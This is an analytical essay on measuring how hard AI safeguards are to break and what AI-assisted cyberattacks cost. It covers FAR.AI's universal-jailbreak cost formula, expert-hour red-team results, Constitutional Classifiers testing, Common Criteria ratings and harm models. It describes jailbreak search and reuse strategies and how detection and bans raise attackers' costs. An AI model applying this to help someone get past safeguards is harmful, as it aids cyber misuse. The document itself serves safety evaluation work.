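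BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* is an independent benchmark that tests each model on 100 simulated web services and leaves models unranked if they refuse too often. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved none, and its test cost $2.73. The lower bound on its cost per success is 91 cents, which is below the $1.24 of the cheapest ranked model. Haiku is clearly weak at these tasks, but $2.73 of testing is too little to show that it is poor value.

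Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more of the CyScenarioBench attack workflows than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per success level with GPT-5.5's or slightly above it. A higher average doesn't necessarily mean worse value, because a newer model may also solve harder challenges that cost more. If an old model solves one challenge for $50, and a new one solves it for $40 and also solves a harder one for $400, the new model's average is $220, even though it solved the first challenge for less.

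### When a failure costs more than money

Cost per success is a useful measure for attackers who have many possible targets, can retry freely and lose little when they fail. It is the wrong measure for a state agency trying to enter one specific system, where a single failure may expose the operation, alert the defenders or permanently close the route. Irregular acknowledges that in such cases the chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than the cost.

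Suppose model A succeeds in 2% of runs at $1 each, and model B in 80% of runs at $400 each. A success costs $50 on average with A and $500 with B. A criminal who attacks thousands of small companies would do better with A, while a spy with one chance at a ministry would do better with B, which is 40 times as likely to work.

Even a small cost per failure can change which model an attacker would choose. Suppose model A fails 49 times per success and model B fails once per four successes. If each failure costs the attacker an extra $10, for example because the target blocks a server address, a success costs $540 with A and about $503 with B. Model usage alone costs $50 per success with A and $500 with B, so counting only usage would still make A look ten times cheaper.

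### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

Irregular's examples give the cost of running a model that is trying to complete the task. With a closed model, an attacker may first have to pay for a way past its safeguards. For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues estimate this cost as the average spending on model usage needed to find one universal jailbreak. They define a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a field.

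Their imagined attacker has a pool of candidates, each a combination of known jailbreak techniques, and goes through them in random order. The attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. Survivors get a full test of 103 requests, and the search ends when one passes. The cost is

cost of a universal jailbreak = *e* × (8 + 95 × *g*) × (*V*/*W*) × *R*

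The price of one attempt, *e*, comes from the number of tokens used and the provider's prices. A provider could therefore double its measured security by doubling its prices, without blocking any more attempts.

The bracketed term is the average number of attempts per candidate. Screening takes eight attempts for every candidate, and the full test takes another 95 for the share that passes, *g*. The screen takes few attempts and rejects few effective jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests passes 97% of the time, while one that works on 20% passes only about 6% of the time.

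The full test is long because reliability is hard to prove. With 103 requests, the attacker has an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 75% one with the same confidence would take 441 requests. Real attackers might skip the full test, since someone whose jailbreak has worked eight times out of eight can start using it right away.

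The attacker goes through *V*/*W* candidates, where *V* is the size of the pool and *W* is the expected number of candidates in it that would pass both tests. If ten in 1,000 would pass, the attacker tries about 100. *W* is a sum of probabilities rather than a count because Timm and colleagues discount candidates with middling results. They give a candidate that worked on 75% of requests a little over a one-in-three chance of passing the full test, compared with about 97% for one that worked on 80%.

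*R* corrects for near-duplicates. Ten jailbreaks that all rely on one trick reveal a single weakness, while ten unrelated ones reveal ten. The overlap between two jailbreaks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique common to the whole pool. For ten equally reliable jailbreaks,

*R* = 1 + 9 × average overlap

so *R* is 1 if they have nothing in common, 2.8 if the average overlap is 20%, and 10 if they are identical.

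This correction doesn't suit the attacker the formula describes. Someone who draws candidates at random from a pool of 1,000, ten of which work, will need about 100 draws whether or not those ten resemble one another. Similarity matters later, when the provider fixes one weakness and all the jailbreaks that depend on it fail together. *R* therefore overstates the cost of the search, but it is useful because it partly reflects how easily the provider could repair the model.

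### What the cyber jailbreaks cost

| Model | Cost with screening | Cost without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $206 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $581 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |

Screening makes the search nearly five times cheaper on Grok and eleven times cheaper on Gemini. According to the formula, these savings mean that about 15% of candidates passed the screen on Grok and about 2% on Gemini, so an attacker on Gemini rarely has to pay for the full test.

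FAR.AI also publishes much lower prices. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 per universal cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5. This simple average divides the money spent on the search by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so it is Irregular's metric with a jailbreak as the success. It does not correct for near-duplicates or include the 103-request test. Across all the study's fields, which also include chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, the simple averages are $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Grok's overall average is higher than its cyber average because a jailbreak that works in several fields counts only once.

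The announcement's claim that both models "broke for under $300" is true of the simple averages, but breaking Gemini costs more than $300 in every field by the fuller formula.

The assumptions affect the prices more than the ranking. Increasing the screen from eight requests to 30 raises the median cost over the five fields from $164 to $323 for Grok and from $393 to $979 for Gemini. Under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, Grok stayed the cheapest to break and the two models with no successes stayed the most expensive.

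One of their results shows why the dollar figures shouldn't be taken literally. The estimated cost falls when a jailbreak has to work on a larger share of requests. But a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests also works on 60%, so finding one can't be easier. The estimate falls because, with the margin fixed at ten percentage points, the statistical test needs about 142 requests when the required share is 60% and only 25 when it is 90%.

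Grading errors raise the cyber prices. FAR.AI's grader missed 11.4% of compliant cyber responses, so a jailbreak would have to work on about 85% of requests to reach the 75% measured success rate needed to pass. Some jailbreaks that did reach 75% probably failed, which makes universal jailbreaks look rarer than they are.

All these prices come from tests in July 2026, and both OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, have released newer models since. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear, but in mid-November *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave results only for the original four.

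### The $14,200 lower bound

No candidate was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an enormous or infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace *W* with 3, following the rule of three. The lower bound is then the cost of testing a third of the pool.

That cost should depend heavily on screening, because a candidate that fails the screen takes eight attempts instead of 103. If every candidate failed the screen, the bound would be 8/103 of $14,200, or about $1,100. Some candidates may have passed the screen and failed later, which would raise the figure, but it would be near $14,200 only if almost every candidate passed the screen.

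The study's sensitivity analysis shows the same problem. When a candidate has to work on seven of the eight screening requests, the bound is still $12,500. By the formula, about 87% of the candidates would have had to pass. Safeguards that weak would not have stopped every jailbreak in the study, so the published bound probably doesn't use the real pass rate.

It doesn't seem to use each model's real price per attempt either. The same $14,200 appears for biology on Grok and Gemini, where the random search also found nothing. For a pool of 1,000 candidates, that figure implies 41 cents per attempt. But Grok's simple average was $58 for each of 63 jailbreaks, so the whole search cost about $3,700. That search included at least 40,000 attempts, so each cost at most nine cents. At that price, Grok's bound for biology would be about $3,100 even without screening.

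These problems don't change the ranking, since $1,100 is still more than Gemini's $581 for cyber, but they make the gap much smaller. On the published figures, a cyber jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs at least 69 times as much as one for Grok. With a bound of $1,100, it costs at least five times as much. The announcement's gap is larger than either, at more than a hundredfold, because it compares the $58 simple average with a bound from the fuller formula.

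Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists. The rule of three supports a weaker claim about the average attacker. If three candidates in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100, and screening those 100 at 41 cents an attempt would cost about $330. The bound also covers only this pool of fixed jailbreaks. The study excluded methods that adapt to the model's responses, and these might work even if the whole pool fails.

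### Adding the two costs together

An attacker who needs a jailbreak pays once to find it and then pays for every run:

cost per success = *J*/*n* + *m*/(*c* × (1 − *t*))

*J* is the one-off cost of getting the model to comply, *n* is the number of successes the attacker gets before the jailbreak stops working, and *m* is the average cost of a run. As before, *c* × (1 − *t*) is the success rate *s* after the jailbreak tax, so the second term is Irregular's expected cost per success for a jailbroken model.

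The table applies the formula to Irregular's cryptography challenge, where the second term is $224 if the jailbreak tax is zero. The jailbreak costs are FAR.AI's cyber figures, along with the recalculated bound of $1,100. The combinations are only illustrative because the two organisations tested different models.

| Cost of the jailbreak (*J*) | 1 success | 10 successes | 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
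| $206 | $430 | $245 | $226 |
| $581 | $805 | $282 | $230 |
| $1,100 | $1,324 | $334 | $235 |
| $14,200 | $14,424 | $1,644 | $366 |

The cost of a single success depends almost entirely on the strength of the safeguards. But if an attacker gets 100 successes from the same jailbreak, a 69-fold difference in *J* changes the cost per success by only about 60%.

This makes *n* as important as *J*, and providers have some control over it. Suppose each run has a probability *d* of leading the provider to detect and block the jailbreak. The jailbreak then lasts for 1/*d* runs on average and produces *s*/*d* successes. Substituting this for *n* gives

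cost per success = (*m* + *d* × *J*) / *s*

The risk of detection adds an expected surcharge of *d* × *J* to every run, where *d* is the chance of detection per run and *J* is the cost of finding a jailbreak. With the $206 jailbreak, a success on the cryptography challenge costs $224 without detection, $345 with a 1% chance of detection per run, and about $1,440 with a 10% chance. Detecting jailbreaks ten times as quickly therefore raises the surcharge as much as making jailbreaks ten times as expensive to find. A leaderboard that reports only *J* doesn't show the benefit of fast detection by providers.

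On an open-weight model that attackers run themselves, *n* can grow without limit and *J*/*n* shrinks towards zero.

A more expensive jailbreak can cost less per success if it does less damage to the model's capability. Suppose one jailbreak costs $206 but halves the model's capability, while another costs $581 and does no damage. A single success on the cryptography challenge costs $654 in total with the first and $805 with the second. Over ten successes, the first costs $469 per success and the second $282. FAR.AI's grader doesn't check whether answers are correct, so we can't tell from its prices whether the search found a jailbreak that reduces capability.

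FAR.AI's figures are also an uncertain guide to *J*. They may be too low for a long attack, because Timm and colleagues tested single chat messages, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and a jailbreak that works there may fail somewhere in an agent's hundreds of steps. For a narrow task, they may be too high. An attacker who needs help with one exploit doesn't need a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of all cyber requests, and one that works only on that exploit may be cheaper to find.

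The formula assumes that refusals are free once the attacker has a jailbreak. This is reasonable when a filter blocks the request at once, but some models do a lot of work before refusing. If half the requests end in a refusal that costs as much as a full run, the second term doubles.

### Costs outside the formula

Model prices change quickly. Irregular warns that a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 a year later, and suggests publishing token counts so that readers can recalculate the cost. If a model became 100 times cheaper without becoming more capable, a $100,000 attack would cost $1,000. In the combined formula, a general fall in prices would reduce both *m* and the part of *J* that comes from testing candidates, so old estimates of either would overstate the cost of an attack.

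For people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, *m* is mostly electricity. The hardware is a one-off expense that belongs with *J*, except that it remains useful after the attack and for other purposes. If they rent a server instead, most of that expense becomes a cost per run. Two evaluators could report very different costs for the same attack, depending on whether they assume the attacker already owns the equipment.

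Account bans add a cost that depends on how easily the attacker can open a new account. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave describes bans as weak because attackers can get around them cheaply with resold accounts. He proposes a minimum deposit, which would make each new account expensive without requiring users to prove who they are.

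The deposit could matter more than the usage bill. Suppose a search for a jailbreak takes 2,000 requests and the provider bans an account after every 100. The attacker needs 20 accounts, which add $400 to *J* at $20 each. If each account also required a $1,000 deposit, forfeited when the account is banned, the deposits would add $20,000. FAR.AI's formula has no term for bans, so introducing such a deposit would not change a provider's leaderboard price.

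The largest omission is probably labour. FAR.AI's prices assume that the attacker already has its software for combining and testing jailbreaks, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that they are not market prices. An attacker who spent 40 hours building similar tools, at $50 an hour, would add $2,000 to *J*, nearly ten times the $206 for Grok. Irregular's costs also leave out the work of building a good agent, and an attacker without one would succeed less often and pay more for each success. The Cognitive Revolution reports that the best-defended closed models can take a determined expert weeks to break, so wages for breaking them could easily exceed the bill for model usage.

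## Expert hours until safeguards fail

Some evaluators measure the strength of safeguards by the hours that skilled people need to get past them. Researchers proposed a similar measure for ordinary computer systems in the 1990s and even then noticed most of its problems.

### Effort in place of time

Engineers describe a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) sought a similar measure for security. Official ratings at the time graded the safeguards built into a system, which didn't show how well it would withstand attack. Time is a poor scale for this, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with the effort attackers expend, which includes money, hours, skill, experience and work done away from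 the target, such as practising on another system.

If hours stand in for effort, the security function *R*(*h*) is the probability that a system has not been breached after *h* hours of attack. The hazard rate is the chance of a breach in the next short stretch of work, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant,

*R*(*h*) = exp(−*h*/μ)

where μ is the average number of hours to a breach. With an average of six hours, an attacker has a 15% chance of success within one hour, 63% within six and 95% within 18. This exponential distribution has no memory, so someone who has failed for ten hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as someone who has just started.

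Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons to doubt that the hazard rate stays constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which lowers the rate over time, but they also learn from their failures, which raises it. These effects might roughly cancel out. Some systems may also have no weakness that an attacker could ever find. In that case, *R*(*h*) does not approach zero as *h* grows, and the average number of hours to a breach is infinite.

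In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993), Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues had final-year computer engineering students attack a network of 22 Unix workstations while other people were using it normally. The students had ordinary accounts and physical access to the workstations. The researchers looked for attackers of similar expertise because they had no good way to convert expertise into units of effort.

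Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers rarely succeed in the first phase, while they are learning, and Jonsson and Olovsson attribute any breach at that stage to luck. Success is much more likely in the second phase, when attackers use standard methods, then becomes less likely in the third, when they have to innovate. In the second phase, the times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution.

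This finding gives some support to describing security by an average number of hours, but only while attackers of similar skill work through standard methods. It also concerns the time between breaches, whereas tests of AI safeguards usually report the time to the first breach, which includes any time attackers spend learning.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known measurements of how long experts take to break AI safeguards come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and over seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the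 second.

Each time comes from a single test. If search times follow an exponential distribution and the two models were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in about one of every 41 pairs of tests. The second model was probably harder to break, but the size of the difference is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of about 1 to about 1,600.

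The two experts' tasks also differed. On the first model, the expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, while the second model required a new jailbreak, which took seven hours. In Jonsson and Olovsson's terms, the first search ended in the standard phase and the second in the innovative phase. The seven hours therefore includes time spent discovering a weakness, which the first expert didn't have to do. If the second jailbreak became public and the developer didn't fix the weakness, an expert might need only minutes for that model too.

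The time experts need to break biological safeguards is a poor guide to cyber safeguards, because biology is one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies leads the red team, which simulates attacks on AI models, at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute explains such gaps in two ways. Developers may build a monitoring model for only one category of request, and a category with few harmless uses is easier to block. Cyber requests have many harmless uses, which makes them harder to block.

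### Cyber safeguards in 2026

By May 2026, a cyber jailbreak could take about as long as the biological one. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reports that Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The model was probably GPT-5.5, which AISI had evaluated a few weeks earlier. If so, the team took six hours to develop the jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request in AISI's test.

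The published times for GPT-5.6 are less precise. Penligent reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and added mitigations, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

These times are for government specialists who test models with the developers' cooperation. OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI had extra knowledge of its safeguards, so an equally skilled criminal would probably need longer. How much longer is hard to say, because it depends on what the testers knew and how much it helped them.

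*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower bound of about $14,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a skilled person might still find one for much less. At $200 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000. AISI's experts could invent new methods instead of trying a fixed pool, and they tested the model before OpenAI had responded to their findings.

### Anthropic's 4,720 hours

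Anthropic has published a much larger number for a test in which the safeguards held. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers trained on data that Anthropic generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by these classifiers. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

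Sharma and colleagues had to estimate the hours participants spent because nobody recorded them directly. They based the estimate on usage logs, which record when someone sends a message but not how long they spent thinking or preparing it elsewhere, and calibrated it with participants' own reports of their time. They measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the data and recalculates the estimate each time. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000" hours in the study's abstract is close to the bottom of the range.

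No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, nobody got answers to more than six. Participants still extracted some harmful information, so a looser definition of a breach would have given a much shorter time to failure.

Sharma and colleagues did not count one report that at first looked like a success, because a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the classifiers. But a real attacker faces the whole service, including its errors, and by that standard the test did end in a breach.

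Because no breach occurred, 4,720 hours is only a lower bound on the effort a jailbreak would take, and not a firm one. If every hour had the same chance of success, the rule of three puts the average time to a breach above about 1,600 hours, with 95% confidence. Because the 4,720-hour figure is itself uncertain, that limit could be anywhere from 1,100 to 2,500 hours.

The bound also applies to a prototype that Anthropic could not have released publicly without changes, and whose classifiers refused far more requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues later trained new classifiers for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. Those tests did not estimate expert hours,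 so the 4,720-hour bound does not apply to the more practical version.

Attackers' methods have improved since then. The UK AI Security Institute lists Constitutional Classifiers among the changes that preceded the rise from ten minutes to seven hours, yet by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In February 2026, the institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The best jailbreak in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study nearly always got past Anthropic's newer classifiers. The 2025 hours don't measure the strength of Anthropic's present safeguards, because they come from a test of different software against older attacks.

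### When an hour is not an hour

Adding up the hours of several hundred people treats them as one very persistent attacker, which is correct if the hazard rate is constant. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours on average, 100 people working separately will produce the first one after about an hour, for the same total of 100 hours.

Total hours are misleading if attackers have to learn. If all 405 people Anthropic invited had taken part, they would have averaged about 12 hours each. Suppose a jailbreak requires one person to study the classifiers for 100 hours. Four hundred people who each give up after 12 hours would spend 4,800 hours and find nothing, although any one of them could have succeeded by continuing to 100. The hours also count for less if everybody starts with the same well-known tricks, since testers learn very little from trying one trick for the four-hundredth time. Littlewood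 and colleagues raised both problems, and asked whether a system's owner should fear a few large attacks more than many small ones with the same total effort.

Knowing how the hours were divided among participants would help settle this. If some people had each spent 200 hours without success, that would be stronger evidence that the safeguards can withstand a determined attacker than the same total spread thinly across many people.

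After the first breach, the next may take almost no effort. Littlewood and colleagues observed that some weaknesses allow many further breaches once someone has found them, so they measured the effort to the first breach of each weakness. A jailbreak that took one person seven hours to find can take the next person ten minutes to reuse. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in offensive cyber work. Expert hours are a good measure of how well safeguards protect a model from such a group only if the group has to find its own jailbreak. Attackers can also benefit from other people's failed attempts, because they learn what not to try.

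The number of expert hours also depends on whether the time spent building tools is counted. The Star describes AISI's testers using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused them. Suppose such a tool takes 500 hours to build, and an expert then needs one hour to break each model with it. An evaluator could report one hour or 501 for the first model, or an average of six if the building time is spread over 100 models. Someone who is given the finished tool needs only one hour, provided they can use it as well as its builders. Evaluators who publish a time should therefore state whether it includes building the tools, and how much computing the unattended search used.

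### Adding the hours of the attack itself

The 1993 measure counted all the effort needed to breach the target. With AI misuse, there are two things to get past, the model's safeguards and then the computer system that the attacker actually wants to enter. Hours until a jailbreak cover only the first. The full number of expert hours per successful attack is

expert hours per success = *B*/*n* + *w*/*s*

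This is the earlier cost formula with hours in place of dollars. *B* is the number of hours needed to bypass the safeguards, and *w* is the number of hours the expert spends setting up each attempt, supervising the model and checking the result. As before, *n* is the number of successes per jailbreak and *s* is the success rate.

Results on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, show how much the second term can matter. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, though AISI's own figure for GPT-5.5 is 3 of 10. The table combines OpenAI's success rates of 20% and 70% with illustrative bypass times. It assumes that each attempt takes an hour of an expert's time and that a jailbreak doesn't reduce capability.

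| Bypass time | Success rate | Total hours for 1 success | For 10 | For 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20% | 11 | 56 | 506 |
| 6 hours | 70% | 7 | 20 | 149 |
| 60 hours | 70% | 61 | 74 | 203 |

The third model is ten times as secure as the first if measured only by bypass time, and a single attack with it takes the attacker longer. But from the 16th success onwards, the total time is lower than with the first model because the attacker wastes fewer hours on failed attempts. A developer that releases a more capable model with much stronger safeguards may therefore still reduce the work a long campaign takes.

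Whether the model helps depends on how long the attack would take without it. Suppose an expert working alone needs 20 hours. With a bypass time of six hours and a 70% success rate, the model saves about 13 hours on the first attack. With a bypass time of 60 hours, it saves no time overall until the fourth attack. At 1,600 hours, the rough lower limit for Anthropic's prototype, the attacker would have to carry out 87 attacks with the same jailbreak to save time overall, and the provider could notice during any of the first 86.

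Evaluators can't infer a model's resistance to attacks from its capability, or the reverse. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a science benchmark, with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

The formula makes the task hours look easier to measure than they are. Active defenders in a real intrusion would add hours to *w*. But a model that never finishes an attack may still save an expert a lot of work. On another AISI range, called Doing Life, GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts but never completed the attack. Its success rate is zero, so the formula gives an infinite number of hours. An expert who could do the last two steps by hand might need far less time than one who had to do all 23. To find out, an evaluator would have to time how long people working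 with the model take to complete the attack.

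## Success at a fixed attacker skill and budget

Attempts, dollars and expert hours all measure how much effort a success takes. An evaluator can instead fix the person and the effort in advance, say a novice with eight hours and $100, and report how often such people succeed. If everyone fails, the effort per success is undefined, but the success rate is still easy to interpret: it is measured as 0%, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate. Refusals, wrong answers and account bans count automatically, because each uses up some of the eight hours. But the rate applies only to the attacker the evaluator described, so the description has to include everything that affects the outcome.

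### Rating what an attack demands

Laboratories that certify ordinary security products already have a checklist for such descriptions. It comes from the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard that rates the "attack potential" needed to exploit a weakness. Evaluators score five factors and add the points. O'Donoghue (2026) gives the range for each factor in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*.

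| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a week: 1 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Critical: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Multiple bespoke items: 9 |

The total determines which attackers a product can resist, on a scale of Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High. A product that resists Moderate attackers may still have weaknesses, but only attackers with High potential or more can exploit them.

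Under the Common Criteria, very different attackers can get almost the same total. A layman who needs more than six months, with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access, scores 19. A team of experts with critical inside knowledge who need less than a week, with the same equipment and access, scores 20. The Common Criteria accept this because the factors can partly replace one another, as when expertise saves time. They also warn that the point values are "not mathematically proven". For AI models, reporting the five factors is safer than reporting the total, because a safeguard that stops the layman may not stop the experts.

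An AI model can replace expertise, so an evaluator who wants to measure how much the model helps has to score the expertise of the person alone. If the score covered the person and the model together, a novice with a very capable model would count as an expert, and the model would seem to add nothing. Certifiers have only begun to consider this problem. O'Donoghue, who chairs a group on attack methods at the industry body GlobalPlatform, lists agentic AI as a "new topic" in rating the time an attack takes.

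A variant of the scheme for smartcards gives separate scores for finding an attack and for carrying it out. This would suit jailbreaks, which are much harder to find than to copy. The variant is less suited to long intrusions, because it hardly covers attacks with several parts. O'Donoghue describes an exploit for the protected area of a phone's processor that combined four flaws. Finding each one scored only six to eight points. Adding the four scores would count the same expert four times, while using only the highest would ignore the work of finding the other three.

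Some AI researchers describe attackers by class instead of by points. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses classes that range from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced state. Its "technical non-expert" has some technical skill but little or no cybersecurity knowledge. This attacker has a budget of up to $1,000, several weeks, and access to commercial AI models. The description is specific enough for an evaluator to recruit and test people who fit it.

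### From effort to yearly harm

A success rate for one kind of attacker doesn't show how much harm to expect, which also depends on how many people attack and how long they persist. The Common Criteria discuss motivation but describe deriving the probability of an attack from it as difficult. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead combines expert estimates of the missing quantities with measurements of the safeguards. The attacker in this safety case is a novice with less than $30,000.

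The model starts with two curves that give a novice's chance of success, *p*(*h*), after *h* hours of work. One is for novices with no AI assistant, and the other is for novices whose assistant never refuses. Experts estimate both, using capability tests for the second.

To measure the effect of safeguards, the developer hires skilled testers and records how many harmful requests each gets answered over time. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an unrestricted model's answer. A jailbreak that ruins the answers therefore earns little credit. The developer doesn't ban the testers' accounts but adds the delay a ban would have caused to their recorded time, using an estimate from a separate test.

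These hours shift the curve for the unrestricted assistant to the right. If a novice needs *h* hours of work to reach a certain chance of success, and getting the necessary requests answered takes *E* extra hours, then

*p*(*h* + *E*) with safeguards = *p*(*h*) without safeguards

Suppose a novice with an unrestricted assistant has a 20% chance of success after 300 hours. If the assistant instead has safeguards that take another 200 hours to evade, the novice needs 500 hours to reach the same chance.

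How much this matters depends on how many novices would continue for 500 hours. Experts therefore also estimate the spread of effort, *f*(*h*), which describes how long different attackers persist before they give up. With *M* attempts a year and an average harm of *L* per success,

yearly harm = *M* × *L* × ∫ *p*(*h*) *f*(*h*) d*h*

The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers, weighted by how long they persist. The harm that the assistant adds is the yearly harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the yearly harm with no assistant. (The published formula for the case with no assistant has a misprint and uses the curve for the unrestricted one.)

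When safeguards are very strong, the shift could produce an estimate that releasing the assistant reduces harm. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make the same requests as before, however long it takes to get them answered, so someone who spends all their time on failed jailbreaks does worse than someone who has no assistant. In reality, many would give up on the assistant and work without it. Using whichever of the two curves is higher at each point would correct this.

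The model can also estimate what happens when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue as if the assistant had no safeguards. Because attempts take a long time, the harm rises gradually. With the example settings, the harm takes three months to pass the developer's limit, so the developer has time to fix the safeguards or restrict access within the one month that the safety case allows.

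That delay would be much shorter for many cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on the Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours. An attacker running these back to back would finish about 46 in a month. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem and call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

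### A worked example with three attackers

This simplified example has three classes of attacker and uses invented numbers. Attackers in the same class spend the same number of hours on an attempt, and their chance of success with AI is proportional to the hours left after they bypass the safeguards.

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Hours per attempt | Hours to bypass safeguards | Harm per success |
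|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1,000 | 20 | 60 | $10,000 |
| Skilled criminal | 100 | 100 | 40 | $100,000 |
| Professional team | 10 | 1,000 | 25 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose an unrestricted model gives the skilled criminal a 50% chance of success in 100 hours. With safeguards, the criminal spends 40 of those hours finding a jailbreak, which leaves 60 for the attack and lowers the chance to 30%. The novice runs out of time before finding a jailbreak, so their chance of success is the same as without AI.

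| Attacker | No AI | AI without safeguards | AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1%, $0.1 million | 10%, $1.0 million | 1%, $0.1 million |
| Skilled criminal | 20%, $2.0 million | 50%, $5.0 million | 30%, $3.0 million |
| Professional team | 60%, $6.0 million | 80%, $8.0 million | 78%, $7.8 million |
| Total yearly harm | $8.1 million | $14.0 million | $10.9 million |

Without safeguards, the model adds 122 successful attacks a year and $5.9 million of harm. The safeguards prevent 90% of the added attacks but only 53% of the added harm, because they stop every novice who needs the model and barely slow the professionals. The safeguards would therefore look perfect in a test that recruited only novices and almost useless in one that recruited only professionals.

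The 53% also depends on a guess about how much harm a professional team's success causes. If that success cost victims $100,000 instead of $1 million, the same safeguards would prevent 71% of the added harm.

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes no time to use, the yearly harm returns to $14 million, and successful attacks by novices rise from 10 to 100 a year. This assumes, as Clymer and colleagues do, that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. If it doubled the number of novices, the yearly harm would be $15 million.

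### What skill adds to a search for jailbreaks

FAR.AI has measured the effect of skill on one part of an attack, the search for a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 candidates by combining 67 known techniques at random, and experts composed another 500 from the same techniques. A candidate counts as a success if it is universal in at least one of the study's five fields, even if that field is not cyber.

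| Model | Random candidates | Expert-guided candidates | Expert rate / random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | Undefined |

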